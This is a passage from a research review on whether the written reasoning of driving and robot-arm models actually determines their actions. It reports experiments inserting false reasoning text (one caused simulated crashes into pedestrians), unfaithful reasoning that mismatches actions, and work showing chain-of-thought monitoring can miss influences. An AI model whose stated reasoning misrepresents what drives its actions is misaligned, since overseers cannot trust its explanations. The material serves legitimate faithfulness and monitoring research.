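Here $o$ is the observation, $z$ the written answers, $h$ the planning token, $a$ the path and $c$ a route command such as "turn left". The planning token is a bottleneck, but a person cannot read it, and the text is only one of its inputs. The planner produces six paths, one for each command. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) explains that the command determines which path is kept and that the language model never receives it. ORION's text can therefore change the shape of a path, but not whether the car turns left or right.

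AutoVLA generates its reasoning text and its path as a single sequence. After the text, it picks short movements one at a time from a fixed list, and each choice can depend on the images, the text and the earlier movements.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, in which a language model writes one sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." A second network then refines random numbers in ten steps into a path covering about six seconds. At every step it reads the language model's stored internal states for the images, the car's recent motion and the sentence. The images can therefore influence the path without going through the text, as they can in AutoVLA and ORION.

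Alpamayo 1.5 keeps this design. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026), it uses a newer language model, Cosmos-Reason2, and was trained further with reinforcement learning. Any difference between R1 and 1.5 could come from either change. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists a later model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which neither study tested.

### Agreement in a simulator

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran ORION and both Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each scenario contained one thing relevant to the driving decision, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign.

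Nguyen and colleagues first measured how well the text agreed with the planned speed, without changing anything. Three language models judged whether each text meant speeding up, keeping speed or slowing down, and a set of rules classified the planned speed in the same way. "Maintain speed" can mean accelerating when a car has almost stopped, so the rules allowed two classes in ambiguous cases, and the researchers counted any overlap as agreement. They averaged the results over each metre of road so that a long wait at a red light would not dominate the score.

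ORION's text agreed with its planned speed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement was similar in some scenarios but fell to 47% within 10 m of a crossing pedestrian and to 13% at 10 to 20 m from a stopped car in its lane.

Timing explains much of Alpamayo's low score. It braked early and then crept towards the obstacle while its text still called for deceleration. Between 2 and 4 m/s, nearly all its planned speeds counted as "keeping speed", regardless of the text. A car that has already braked for the reason given in its text can therefore count as a mismatch.

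ORION's high score is also less reassuring because its texts were often wrong. When a pedestrian stood or walked in its lane, 50% to 72% of the texts mentioned something that was not there. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 126 of the texts by hand and found that 14.3% contradicted themselves, compared with less than 0.2% for the Alpamayo models.

### Replacing ORION's text

For the intervention, Nguyen and colleagues used roads with no traffic or pedestrians and replaced the models' reasoning text. When they reinserted each model's own text, Alpamayo's paths did not change and ORION's moved by less than 2 mm.

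They then took a text that ORION had written just before it braked and inserted it at every step of another run. This text shortened the path planned for the next three seconds by 0.437 m on average. Shuffling its words barely changed the effect (0.429 m). Replacing the whole text with repetitions of "depicts", a word that ORION used in every text on this route, shortened the path by 0.846 m.

The braking text described a clear road and concluded that the car should maintain its speed and follow the lane, so its effect contradicted its meaning even before the shuffling. Texts that recommend stopping are a better test, and the table includes them in a larger set of nine runs on the urban road.

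| Text given to ORION | Change in planned distance over 3 s |
|---|---|
| Its own text, reinserted | 0.000 m |
| Text written before braking | −0.426 m |
| The same text, words shuffled | −0.417 m |
| "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.818 m |
| "depicts", 3 times per answer | +0.232 m |
| "depicts", 150 times per answer | −3.716 m |
| Car ahead, keep speed | +0.217 m |
| Pedestrian in the lane, stop | +0.187 m |
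| Animal in the lane, stop | +0.205 m |
| Red light, stop | +0.220 m |
| Clear road, accelerate | +0.172 m |

All three texts that recommended stopping made the path longer. When the car drove with these texts, its average speed rose from 6.45 m/s to more than 8 m/s.

The car and pedestrian texts begin with the same description of the street and then give opposite advice, but their effects differed by only 3 cm, and by 1 mm on a second, suburban road. Nguyen and colleagues also found that at many steps, changing the generic scene description altered the effect of the braking text, but changing the listed objects and the decision did not.

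So ORION's path does depend on its text, but on features such as length and particular words. A person reading the text could not work out how it affects the path.

### Replacing Alpamayo's text

Nguyen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Alpamayo 1.5. They inserted sentences in the model's usual style about obstacles that were not on the road, and the model responded as a reader would expect.

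| Sentence given to Alpamayo 1.5 | Planned distance over 2 s, urban road | Effect size | Planned distance over 2 s, suburban road | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sentence, reinserted | 0.000 m | 0.00 | 0.000 m | 0.00 |
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.083 m | +0.60 | +0.233 m | +0.69 |
| Stop for the pedestrian | −0.346 m | −0.98 | −0.334 m | −0.97 |
| Stop for the stationary car | −0.391 m | −1.04 | −0.328 m | −0.93 |

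The effect size is Cohen's $d$, which divides the average change by its typical variation. A value near 1 means a large and fairly regular effect, even if the change in metres is small. The conditions did not include a paraphrase, but unfamiliar wording would be unlikely to lengthen the path for one sentence and shorten it for the others. On the urban road, the sentence about accelerating and the sentence about the car led to paths 0.47 m apart.

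The small changes added up in the closed loop. With the sentence about a stationary car, the simulated car was 2.1 m behind the unmodified run after 2 seconds, 10.2 m behind after 4 seconds and 20.1 m behind after 5.9 seconds (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0 m). With the sentence about a pedestrian, it fell 14.9 m behind. The sentence about accelerating made no clear difference, probably because a car on an empty road already had little reason to be slow.

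On the suburban road it did have such a reason. Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck there in all four unmodified trials, while its text mentioned nonexistent speed bumps and animals. With the accelerating sentence inserted, it finished the route in all four. This is good evidence that the invented obstacles in the text helped stop the car.

Alpamayo R1's planned distance changed in the same directions, but by less. It rose by 0.051 m with the sentence about accelerating, and fell by 0.043 m with the one about a pedestrian and by 0.066 m with the one about a car.

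### False text and real obstacles

Nguyen and colleagues then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted a sentence telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. Without the sentence, the car always stopped.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the false sentence |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

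Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override faint visual evidence but not strong visual evidence. The difference between the pedestrian and car results supports this. The results for the two pedestrian positions differ by only one trial, which is too few to show that moving the pedestrian mattered. Cars and pedestrians also differ in more than visibility, and the model may have learned to respond to them differently.

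Whether the reasoning text explains the model's action depends on the scene. If Alpamayo 1.5 writes that it is stopping for a car that fills the lane, the sentence is true, but the model would have stopped even if it had written the opposite. Near a pedestrian at the kerb, the text can determine whether the model stops.

### Editing text on recorded roads

Alpamayo was trained on real-world video, so CARLA's simulated graphics differed from its training data. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may have made the model worse at interpreting images and exaggerated the influence of its text. Manalu and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the Alpamayo models on 349 recorded events from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's driving dataset. They also tested AutoVLA on these events, and both AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset.

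They made all the edits in the first section's table except shuffling. The table below gives the average distance in metres between the original and new paths, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. The last column gives the change when they blanked the cameras, without that subtraction.

| Model and recordings | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Altered decision | Negation | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
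| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

In Alpamayo 1.5, the three edits that changed the meaning of the reasoning text had 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the text moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. As with the missing labels in StructNav, an experimenter who tried only deletion would have concluded that the text had no influence.

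AutoVLA and ORION showed the opposite pattern. Deletion and filler had about 16% of the camera effect on average, while changes in meaning had about 3%. But altering AutoVLA's decision had 8% of the camera effect on DriveLM and 10% on PhysicalAI-AV, so the meaning of its text has some effect. For ORION, a rewritten decision moved the path slightly less than a paraphrase did, which is consistent with the results from CARLA.

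The results for Alpamayo R1 are harder to interpret. Altering the decision in its text had 15% of the camera effect, but negating the decision or replacing it with one from another scene had only 2% to 3%. If R1 acted consistently on the meaning of its text, all three changes should have had a clear effect.

The camera scale is useful for comparing models, but it is a strict standard. Blanking the cameras removes every lane line and every other vehicle, so text with a fifth of that effect can still matter. The distances also don't show whether the path moved the way the new text indicated.

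For the object-removal test, Manalu and colleagues erased 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. The new texts consistently stopped mentioning the erased object, so what the models write about objects does depend on the images. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

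### Agreement and dependence come apart

Manalu and colleagues also checked the models' unedited text. They selected scenes in which the text clearly specified left or right and recorded which side of the car's starting line the path ended on.

On DriveLM, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. The results on PhysicalAI-AV allow a comparison on the same recordings:

| Model | Path ends on the stated side | Effect of changed meaning, as a share of the camera effect |
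|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 (89%) | 1% to 10% |
| Alpamayo R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 2% to 15% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 14% to 19% |

AutoVLA's text usually agrees with its path, but the path depends little on what the text means. Alpamayo 1.5's path depends more on the text's meaning, but the direction given in its text, left or right, predicts where the path ends no better than chance. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which each of two properties occurs without the other. It is strong evidence that agreement and dependence are different properties, and that a high score on one does not imply a high score on the other.

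AutoVLA's reasoning text and actions may agree because the model uses the same driving instruction, which it receives in words, to produce both. If the instruction is to turn left, AutoVLA can use it to write "left" and separately to plan a left turn. Correcting the text would then have little effect on the turn.

To see how Alpamayo 1.5 could show the reverse pattern, let $y$ be the sideways position where the path ends, with positive values on the left:

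$$y = r + k\,t$$

Here $r$ is the position that the road and the car's motion would produce by themselves, $t$ is 1 if the text says left and −1 if it says right, and $k$ is the text's influence. Suppose the road bends right, with $r = -4$ m and $k = 0.5$ m. The path ends 3.5 m to the right if the text says left, and 4.5 m to the right if it says right. Changing the text moves the path by a metre in the correct direction, but both paths end on the right, so the measure of agreement would count "left" as a contradiction.

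### Reading a nudge from the end of a path

This matters because many of the sideways moves Alpamayo decides on are probably small. *Alpamayo-R1* lists turns and lane changes separately from an in-lane nudge, a temporary shift that gives an obstacle more room. Several of the examples that Manalu and colleagues publish are nudges, though they do not report how many of the 155 scenes contained one.

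The end of the path is a poor place to look for a nudge. On a bend of radius $R$, a car that follows the lane for a distance $s$ ends up sideways of its starting line by about

$$\frac{s^2}{2R}$$

At 10 m/s, a car covers 60 m in six seconds. On a gentle bend with a radius of 450 m, the curve alone shifts the endpoint sideways by about $60^2/900 = 4$ m, eight times as much as a half-metre nudge. The car may also have returned to the middle of the lane before the path ends, in which case the endpoint doesn't show the nudge even on a straight road.

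The 46% figure therefore does not show whether Alpamayo 1.5 describes its steering accurately. The median endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were 0.01 m apart, compared with 7.06 m for AutoVLA on DriveLM. If bends were equally common in both groups, lasting nudges should have left a larger gap, so either the nudges were over by the end of the path or the car often did not make them.

Measuring the car's largest shift from the centre of its lane would help to settle this. So would comparing two paths from the same scene, one planned after "nudge left" and the other after "nudge right". Subtracting one from the other cancels the bend:

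$$(r + k) - (r - k) = 2k$$

Manalu and colleagues already have paths generated from altered decisions. Checking which way those paths changed would show whether the text affects the car's path as its meaning requires.

### Conflicting verdicts on Alpamayo 1.5

Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo's text strong, whereas Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling between reasoning and action as weak in the models they tested. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no influence. They gave Alpamayo 1.5 five incompatible rationales, including emergency braking and turns in both directions, for one scene in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. The planned path stayed the same, even when they hid the camera images and the car's recent motion.

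That result deserves the least weight because it comes from one scene. It is also surprising that the text had no effect when the model had so little else to use. The inserted text may never have reached the part of the model that plans the path. The other two studies found effects in hundreds of plans, so their insertions clearly did reach it.

Those two studies conflict less than their wording suggests. They differ in what they measured:

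- **Images.** The simulator was unfamiliar to Alpamayo, while PhysicalAI-AV is its native format. Weaker vision in CARLA may have left more room for the text.
- **Speed and direction.** Nguyen and colleagues inserted texts about braking and accelerating and measured forward distance. Manalu and colleagues changed speed, direction or both, and combined the results. The road limits how far text can reasonably steer a car sideways, but a car can brake almost anywhere.
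- **Scale.** An average change of 0.39 m is large compared with its own variation, as the effect size of about 1 indicates. A change of 0.64 m is modest compared with blanking every camera. Both descriptions can be true of the same model.

Both studies found that the meaning of the reasoning text affects the path more in Alpamayo 1.5 than in R1 or ORION. The evidence supports treating Alpamayo 1.5's text as a partial cause of what the car does, probably more for speed than for steering. The size of this effect on familiar roads is still unknown, because nobody has yet tested the model on native images in a closed loop.

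Most of *CausalDriveBench* concerns a different question, whether models that understand a scene also drive well in it. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models 7,285 questions about what was influencing the car, such as whether it would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Accuracy on these questions barely correlated with error in the planned path (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but ranked seventh on the questions.

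This comparison is across models, so it does not show whether text influences the path within any one of them. The benchmark tested this more directly by giving each model a changed premise and asking for a new path. ORION produced essentially the same path as before in 98.7% of cases. The correct path was usually different, so ORION was not acting on the changed premise.

### The decoupling hypothesis

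In an earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) proposed more generally that current training methods produce reasoning as a by-product, while the plan comes mainly from other information in the prompt. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

To test it, they built a dataset of about 50,000 driving scenes, each with a prompt that gave the car's speed, recent positions and route in words. They then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different parts of the data removed. The scores below, out of 100, rate driving over three seconds.

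| Version | Score on recorded drives | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning and motion data | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| No motion or route data | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing either the reasoning or the cameras made no difference. A model without camera input may still score well over three seconds by continuing the car's recent motion.

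These are training ablations, so they have the same weakness as the comparisons of room predictors in indoor agents. They show that reasoning was unnecessary for a good score, but a model trained with reasoning might still use it.

Song and colleagues did edit the text of a finished model in one test, although Manalu and colleagues criticise the study for not doing so. They replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue. The scores stayed at 92.39 and 92.17. This supports the hypothesis, but a driving score is a coarse measure of the text's influence, because the path could have shifted by half a metre and still earned nearly the same score. The test also lacked a paraphrase for comparison.

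Changing the motion data gave clearer evidence. Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and the planned manoeuvre reversed direction. In every output they inspected, the reasoning still described the correct manoeuvre for the scene, while the planned path went the other way, matching the false history. This is hard to explain if the path was based on the text.

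They also found that, in the final layer, 27% of the attention during planning went to the motion and route data, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. This result fits the hypothesis but adds little to the evidence from the tests that changed an input, because attention identified the important words poorly in Chen and colleagues' experiments on indoor agents.

ORION fits the hypothesis well and AutoVLA mostly does, but Alpamayo 1.5 does not. Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and found that it did not restore the link, but they rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and the right format, whereas Alpamayo 1.5's training specifically rewarded a match between text and action. The hypothesis is therefore better understood as a description of what often happens when training does not tie the plan to the reasoning than as a limit on what such models can learn.

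### Faithful text can spread mistakes

If a driving model's path depends on its reasoning text, a mistake in the text can cause a driving error, as the simulated crashes with Alpamayo 1.5 show. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness.

Within 10 m of a red light, when ORION's text mentioned the light, it gave the correct colour only 54% of the time. A car that reliably acted on those statements would often drive through red lights. ORION's driving is insensitive to the meaning of its text, which protects it from these errors, but a passenger who reads "the light is red, so I will stop" therefore learns little about why the car stopped.

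A model that is robust to false text can still drive unsafely, because its path can follow a misleading image or a false motion history, as it did in Song and colleagues' models. A gain in faithfulness also need not make driving more dangerous. Alpamayo 1.5 avoided a stopped car that filled the lane despite the false sentence, but on an empty road it responded to text about braking. A model could in principle rely on its text when the images are unclear and ignore the text when the images plainly contradict it. The text would then explain only some of the model's decisions, and a passenger would need to know which kind of scene the car was in to tell whether it explained a particular one.

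Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking the text for invented objects before it reaches the path planner, or limiting how far the text can influence decisions that affect safety. Checking the text suits a model like Alpamayo 1.5, because removing a false speed bump from its text can get the car moving again. The same check on ORION would make the text more accurate, but the effect on the path would depend on incidental features such as the length of the corrected answer.

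## One robot arm, two opposite results: DeepThinkVLA

DeepThinkVLA is a manipulation model, so it controls a robot arm and does not navigate. Two studies from 2026 edited its reasoning text and reached opposite conclusions about whether the arm acts on that text. Their disagreement is relevant to navigation because much of it comes from test design, and anyone testing an indoor navigator will face the same design choices.

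*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that receives camera images and an instruction, writes a short text, and then produces the robot arm's next ten movements in one pass. The text typically lists the objects in view with their positions and ends with the next sub-goal, such as picking up the wine bottle. The movements can depend directly on the images and the instruction, as well as on the text. Yin and colleagues first trained the model to imitate demonstrations with reasoning text added. They then used reinforcement learning to reward completed tasks and correctly formatted text, without checking the text's meaning.

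### Right reasoning under a wrong instruction

The LIBERO benchmark has four suites of ten simulated tasks. In one suite, LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks start from the same scene with the same objects, so only the language instruction specifies whether the arm should turn on the stove or put the wine bottle on the rack. Trinh, Azam and colleagues chose this suite for that reason in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, which they released in March 2026 and expanded in October.

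To create a wrong instruction, they replaced each object name with another from a list of 29, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the milk". In one condition, they did the same to the reasoning text. In another, they took reasoning text the model had written under the right instruction and inserted it into a run with the wrong instruction. Each condition had 600 episodes, 60 per task.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
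|---|---|---|
| Right | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Right | The model's own, with object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Wrong | The model's own, written under the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Written under the right instruction | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, supplying the right text recovered 47.8 percentage points of success. Trinh and colleagues had preregistered this comparison, writing down the test and their prediction before running it. Success rose in all ten tasks, which would happen about once in 1,024 attempts if the text made no difference. The gain ranged from 10 points for putting the wine bottle on the rack to 87 for turning on the stove.

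This is strong evidence that the arm can act on the meaning of the text. The starting image did not show the goal and the instruction named the wrong objects, so the arm must have got the missing information from the text. A wrong instruction still contains some useful words, such as "turn on", but the arm also had those words when it succeeded in only 11.5% of episodes.

Another preregistered prediction failed. Trinh and colleagues had expected success with the inserted text to fall 5 to 15 points short of the normal rate, but it fell 38.0 points short. By their preset rules, this falsified their hypothesis that the text carries the goal almost by itself. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the arm directly, or its conflict with the inserted text may have disrupted the arm. Trinh and colleagues suggest rewording the instruction with synonyms to separate these explanations. They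 reinserted the model's own text at only one moment, where the movement barely changed, so it is still unknown whether inserting text over a whole episode lowers success.

The table also shows that the text's influence depends on the instruction. The arm scored 20.8 points higher with the right text than with the wrong text when the instruction was right, and 47.8 points higher when the instruction was wrong. The comparison is imperfect because Trinh and colleagues produced the two wrong texts differently, but it suggests that the arm depends more on the text when it can't get the goal from the instruction.

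### Correcting the text under a right instruction

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) stud(ies) whether correcting a model's reasoning as it acts can make the model safer. The paper separates two properties. Correctability is whether a system can detect unreliable reasoning and improve it while the model is writing it. Actionability is whether such corrections change behaviour meaningfully and in the intended direction.

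Their correction system, TRUST, uses a separate network that estimates from the images and the words so far whether the finished text will be correct. If the estimate is too low, TRUST changes the probabilities of the ten most likely next words:

$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p(w)\,e^{\beta g(w)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the model's original probability for word $w$, $g(w)$ is the estimated log-odds of a correct text if $w$ comes next, and $\beta$, which was 10 for the arm, sets the strength of the correction. In an invented example, the gripper is empty, but the model gives "place" a 70% probability and "grasp" 30%. If TRUST estimates a 50% chance of a correct text after "place" and 57% after "grasp", the probability of "grasp" rises to about 88%.

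TRUST corrected many of the errors in DeepThinkVLA's text, according to a vision-language model that judged the results. The share of correct claims about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of the next action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But over 1,509 episodes, the arm's success rate barely changed, from 78.9% without TRUST to 78.3% with it. TRUST turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

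Karnik and colleagues then replaced the text directly, keeping the instruction right. They ran the same 100 episodes with each kind of text.

| Text given to DeepThinkVLA | Success | Gripper commands that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 0.0% |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Gripper's holding state reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object identities changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Locations changed | 88% | 24.2% |
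| Intended action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant, though the samples were too small to rule out effects of up to about 10 points. The edits did change the gripper's commands, but reversing "grasp" to "release" changed them less often than gibberish did. The arm therefore reacted to the text without reliably doing what it described. Some of these changes may also come from timing, since an arm that reaches an object slightly later will close its gripper later.

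### Counting stated grasps and releases

Karnik and colleagues also counted how often the gripper did what the model's unedited text described. They searched the text for words about grasping and releasing, which appeared 81% of the time, and measured how the distance between the gripper's fingers changed over the next ten movements. A change of more than 2 mm counted as matching or contradicting the text, depending on its direction. The gripper's movement matched the text in 9.0% of these cases and contradicted it in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, the gripper did not move detectably.

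The 9.0% figure probably understates the text's accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained the model to state its next sub-goal and used changes in the gripper to mark where each sub-goal ended and the next began. The text can therefore correctly mention grasping a bowl throughout the arm's approach, even though the fingers close only at the end.

By a rough calculation, even a model that always did what it wrote would score around 20%. In Trinh and colleagues' runs, a normal LIBERO-Goal episode lasted about 117 steps, or 12 groups of ten movements. Picking up an object and putting it down usually requires closing the gripper once and opening it once. If 81% of the 12 texts mention grasping or releasing, about ten texts state that intent, but the gripper moves only twice.

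The contradictions are harder to attribute to timing, but keywords may still explain some of them. "The arm is now grasping the bowl" describes the present, but "pick up the bowl and release it on the plate" also mentions a release that comes later. Yin and colleagues audited 1,000 texts and found that 36.7% contained terms from at least two stages of a task. A fairer count would use only the immediate sub-goal and give the arm until the next sub-goal to carry it out.

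Even so, when the gripper moved, it moved in the stated direction only 37.5% of the time. Better keyword matching might raise that figure, but it would not affect the editing test, in which Karnik and colleagues reversed the intended action in the text and the arm still completed its tasks.

### Why the results differ

DeepThinkVLA performs almost as well without its text when the instruction is correct. When Yin and colleagues replaced the text with placeholders, average success fell only from 97.0% to 96.5%, and success on LIBERO-Goal from 96.4% to 96.0%. The instruction and images were almost always enough, so correct text could add little. But in Trinh and colleagues' main test, only the text contained the correct goal. This difference explains most of the disagreement over whether correct text helps.

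It does not explain why wrong text was harmful in one study and harmless in the other. Trinh and colleagues found that wrong object names lowered success from 97.3% to 76.5% even when the instruction was correct, whereas Karnik and colleagues found no drop when they changed object identities. Results for nonsense text also conflict. Yin and colleagues reported that random text lowered average success to 85.1%, and to 60.2% on LIBERO-Goal, but gibberish had no clear effect in Karnik and colleagues' test.

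The choice of tasks probably accounts for part of this. Karnik and colleagues used LIBERO-Plus, which covers all four suites and changes their lighting, textures and surrounding objects. In an earlier set of runs on the original suites, Trinh and colleagues found that replacing object names in the text cost 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but much less elsewhere:

| Suite | Loss of success | How much the scene reveals |
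|---|---|---|
| Goal | 19.3 points | Ten different goals share one scene |
| Spatial | 6.2 points | The goal is always a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls |
| Long | 4.7 points | Eight of the nine scenes have only one task |
| Object | 3.2 points | Each scene has only one task |

Wrong names reduced performance less where the scene made the task easier to infer. The average loss across the suites was 8.3 points. Karnik and colleagues' results for changed object identities are compatible with a loss of up to 5 points, so a mix of suites may not fully explain the difference. But they do not break down their 100 episodes by suite, and the expected loss would be smaller if few came from LIBERO-Goal.

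The edits also differed. Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name in the text, while Karnik and colleagues changed only one kind of claim and left texts without such a claim unchanged. Naming the wrong object may also do more harm when that object is in the scene. Trinh and colleagues examined five episodes in which the arm had to turn on the stove while the text named something else. The arm succeeded in the three episodes where the named object was absent. In the other two, the text named cream cheese, which was on the table, and the arm went for it and failed. Five episodes are too few to establish the pattern.

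Both studies describe a model that had completed reinforcement learning, so they probably tested the same version. Yin and colleagues credit that training with making the text useful to the arm. But when they restricted how the arm's joints could move, masking the text lowered success by 3.8 points with reinforcement learning and 4.3 points without it. These similar drops give little reason to think the training changed how much the arm relied on its text.

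Yin and colleagues suggest that the model uses its text when available and otherwise relies on what it sees. This fits the finding that missing text is nearly harmless while false text can do damage, as with the object labels in StructNav. An output can therefore influence an action that the model would have performed well without it.

### Correcting a driving model's text

TRUST had more success with Alpamayo 1.5, the driving model whose planned path responds to the meaning of its text. In one scene, the model's text gave a green light for traffic going straight as the reason to accelerate, although the car was turning left and faced a yellow arrow. When Karnik and colleagues gave the model a text about stopping for the arrow, the new planned path had the car slow down, and the path's average distance from the recorded one fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m.

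They then ran 888 closed-loop simulations of clips from an NVIDIA driving dataset, which should have resembled Alpamayo's training data more than CARLA's graphics did. TRUST raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0% on a separate set of examples. On 300 hard clips, where the unmodified car had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded route, TRUST cut the number with collisions from 46 (15.33%) to 32 (10.67%).

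Choosing clips on which the unmodified car had done badly could have exaggerated the improvement, because some bad runs are due to chance and would go better if repeated. Karnik and colleagues also tested a method that had the model write four texts for each decision and used the one that TRUST's network rated highest. Its collision rate on the hard clips was still 15.33%, which makes such exaggeration less likely.

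The benefit did not extend to the other clips. Across all 888, collisions fell only from 16.22% to 15.32%, a change that was not statistically significant. These percentages correspond to 144 and 136 clips, so collisions on the 588 easier clips rose from 98 to 104. That increase may be chance, but the evidence for a safety benefit comes entirely from the hard clips.

Karnik and colleagues also report that, on the hard clips, the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066 and the total change in speed after those statements went from −8.4 m/s to −24.0 m/s. If these totals are sums over all the statements, the car slowed by an average of less than 0.01 m/s per statement. Experiments that replaced the text and measured the path give better evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 acts on its text.

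### When reasoning has to appear in the text

Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that written reasoning is a reliable guide to a language model when the model cannot do the task without it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) set out the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. A model that can find the answer without writing anything may produce text that merely rationalises it. When the model must write to reach the answer, there is no earlier answer to rationalise, so a reader should be able to see the steps the model depends on.

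DeepThinkVLA normally falls in the first group because it succeeds almost as often with its text masked, so the argument gives no reason to expect its text to be faithful. But Trinh and colleagues found that text can affect an action even when the model doesn't need the text to succeed, so unnecessary text is not always a rationalisation.

In the test with the wrong instruction, the arm needed the text because it supplied information that the experimenters had removed from the instruction. Emmons and colleagues had a different need in mind: a language model solving a hard problem needs text to work through steps that it can't complete all at once. In normal use, DeepThinkVLA writes its text from the same images and instruction that it can use directly to choose its movements, so the text is never the only source of the goal.

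Bürger and colleagues found that necessary text can still leave out important influences. They gave language models difficult problems, such as diagnosing thyroid disease, and counted the text as necessary when a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it. To find out whether a fact about the patient mattered, they compared the rate of correct answers with and without that fact:

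$$R = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

If a model gives the right diagnosis 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% when it is not, then $R = 0.2$, so the patient's sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. In the actual results, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed written reasoning, but the text almost never mentioned it.

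They explain this by distinguishing between needing text to reach an answer and needing it to take a particular fact into account. A model might have to write out a conversion of laboratory values but account for the patient's sex in a single unwritten step. Similarly, a navigation agent might need its notes to keep track of which rooms it has searched, but choose between doorways by their width without mentioning it. They expect, but did not test, that text becomes a reliable record only of influences that the model has to work through over many consecutive steps.

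### Testing a navigation agent both ways

The two DeepThinkVLA studies show why researchers should test an intermediate output both when it is the agent's only source of some information and when the agent can also get that information elsewhere. Testing only the first case can make the output look more important than it usually is, while testing only the second can make it look useless even if the agent would depend on it in other situations.

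The forks in NavBind would suit both tests because each comes with two instructions that call for different branches. With an agent that writes reasoning before it moves, an experimenter could proceed as follows.

1. Run the agent at the fork under each instruction and save both texts.
2. Reinsert each text under its own instruction and check that the agent's move stays the same.
3. Keep the instruction and replace the text with a paraphrase, then with the text written for the other branch. Record which branch the agent takes each time.
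4. Remove the part of the instruction that identifies the branch and insert each text in turn. Repeat with filler text to find out which way the agent goes when nothing tells it where to turn.

In step 3, the instruction and the text conflict, so the experimenter can count how often the agent follows each. Both branches exist, whereas many of the replacement objects in Trinh and colleagues' test were missing from the scene, so a failure there did not show what the arm was trying to do. In step 4, only the text identifies the branch.

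If an agent follows the instruction in step 3 but the text in step 4, it can use its reasoning but normally relies on the instruction. Its text would be a poor explanation of an ordinary turn, but a good one when the instruction is vague. If the agent ignores the text in both steps, correcting the text will not redirect it at that fork.

Memory is a more natural case in which text is the only source of information. Suppose an agent discards old images but keeps a written note that it has searched the bedroom. An experimenter could change "bedroom" to "office" in the note and record whether the agent returns to the bedroom, then repeat the test with the old images still available. If the edit redirects the agent only when the images are gone, the note explains where the agent searches only when it has no images to check the note against.

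## Training agents so that their outputs carry the decision

Editing a trained agent's text or labels can show whether its actions depend on them. Developers can also try to create that dependence during training. Of the methods they have tried, only Causal Self-Talk was developed on an agent that moves through rooms. The others were developed on question-answering networks, image classifiers, a robot arm and a driving model.

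### Modules that do not do their named jobs

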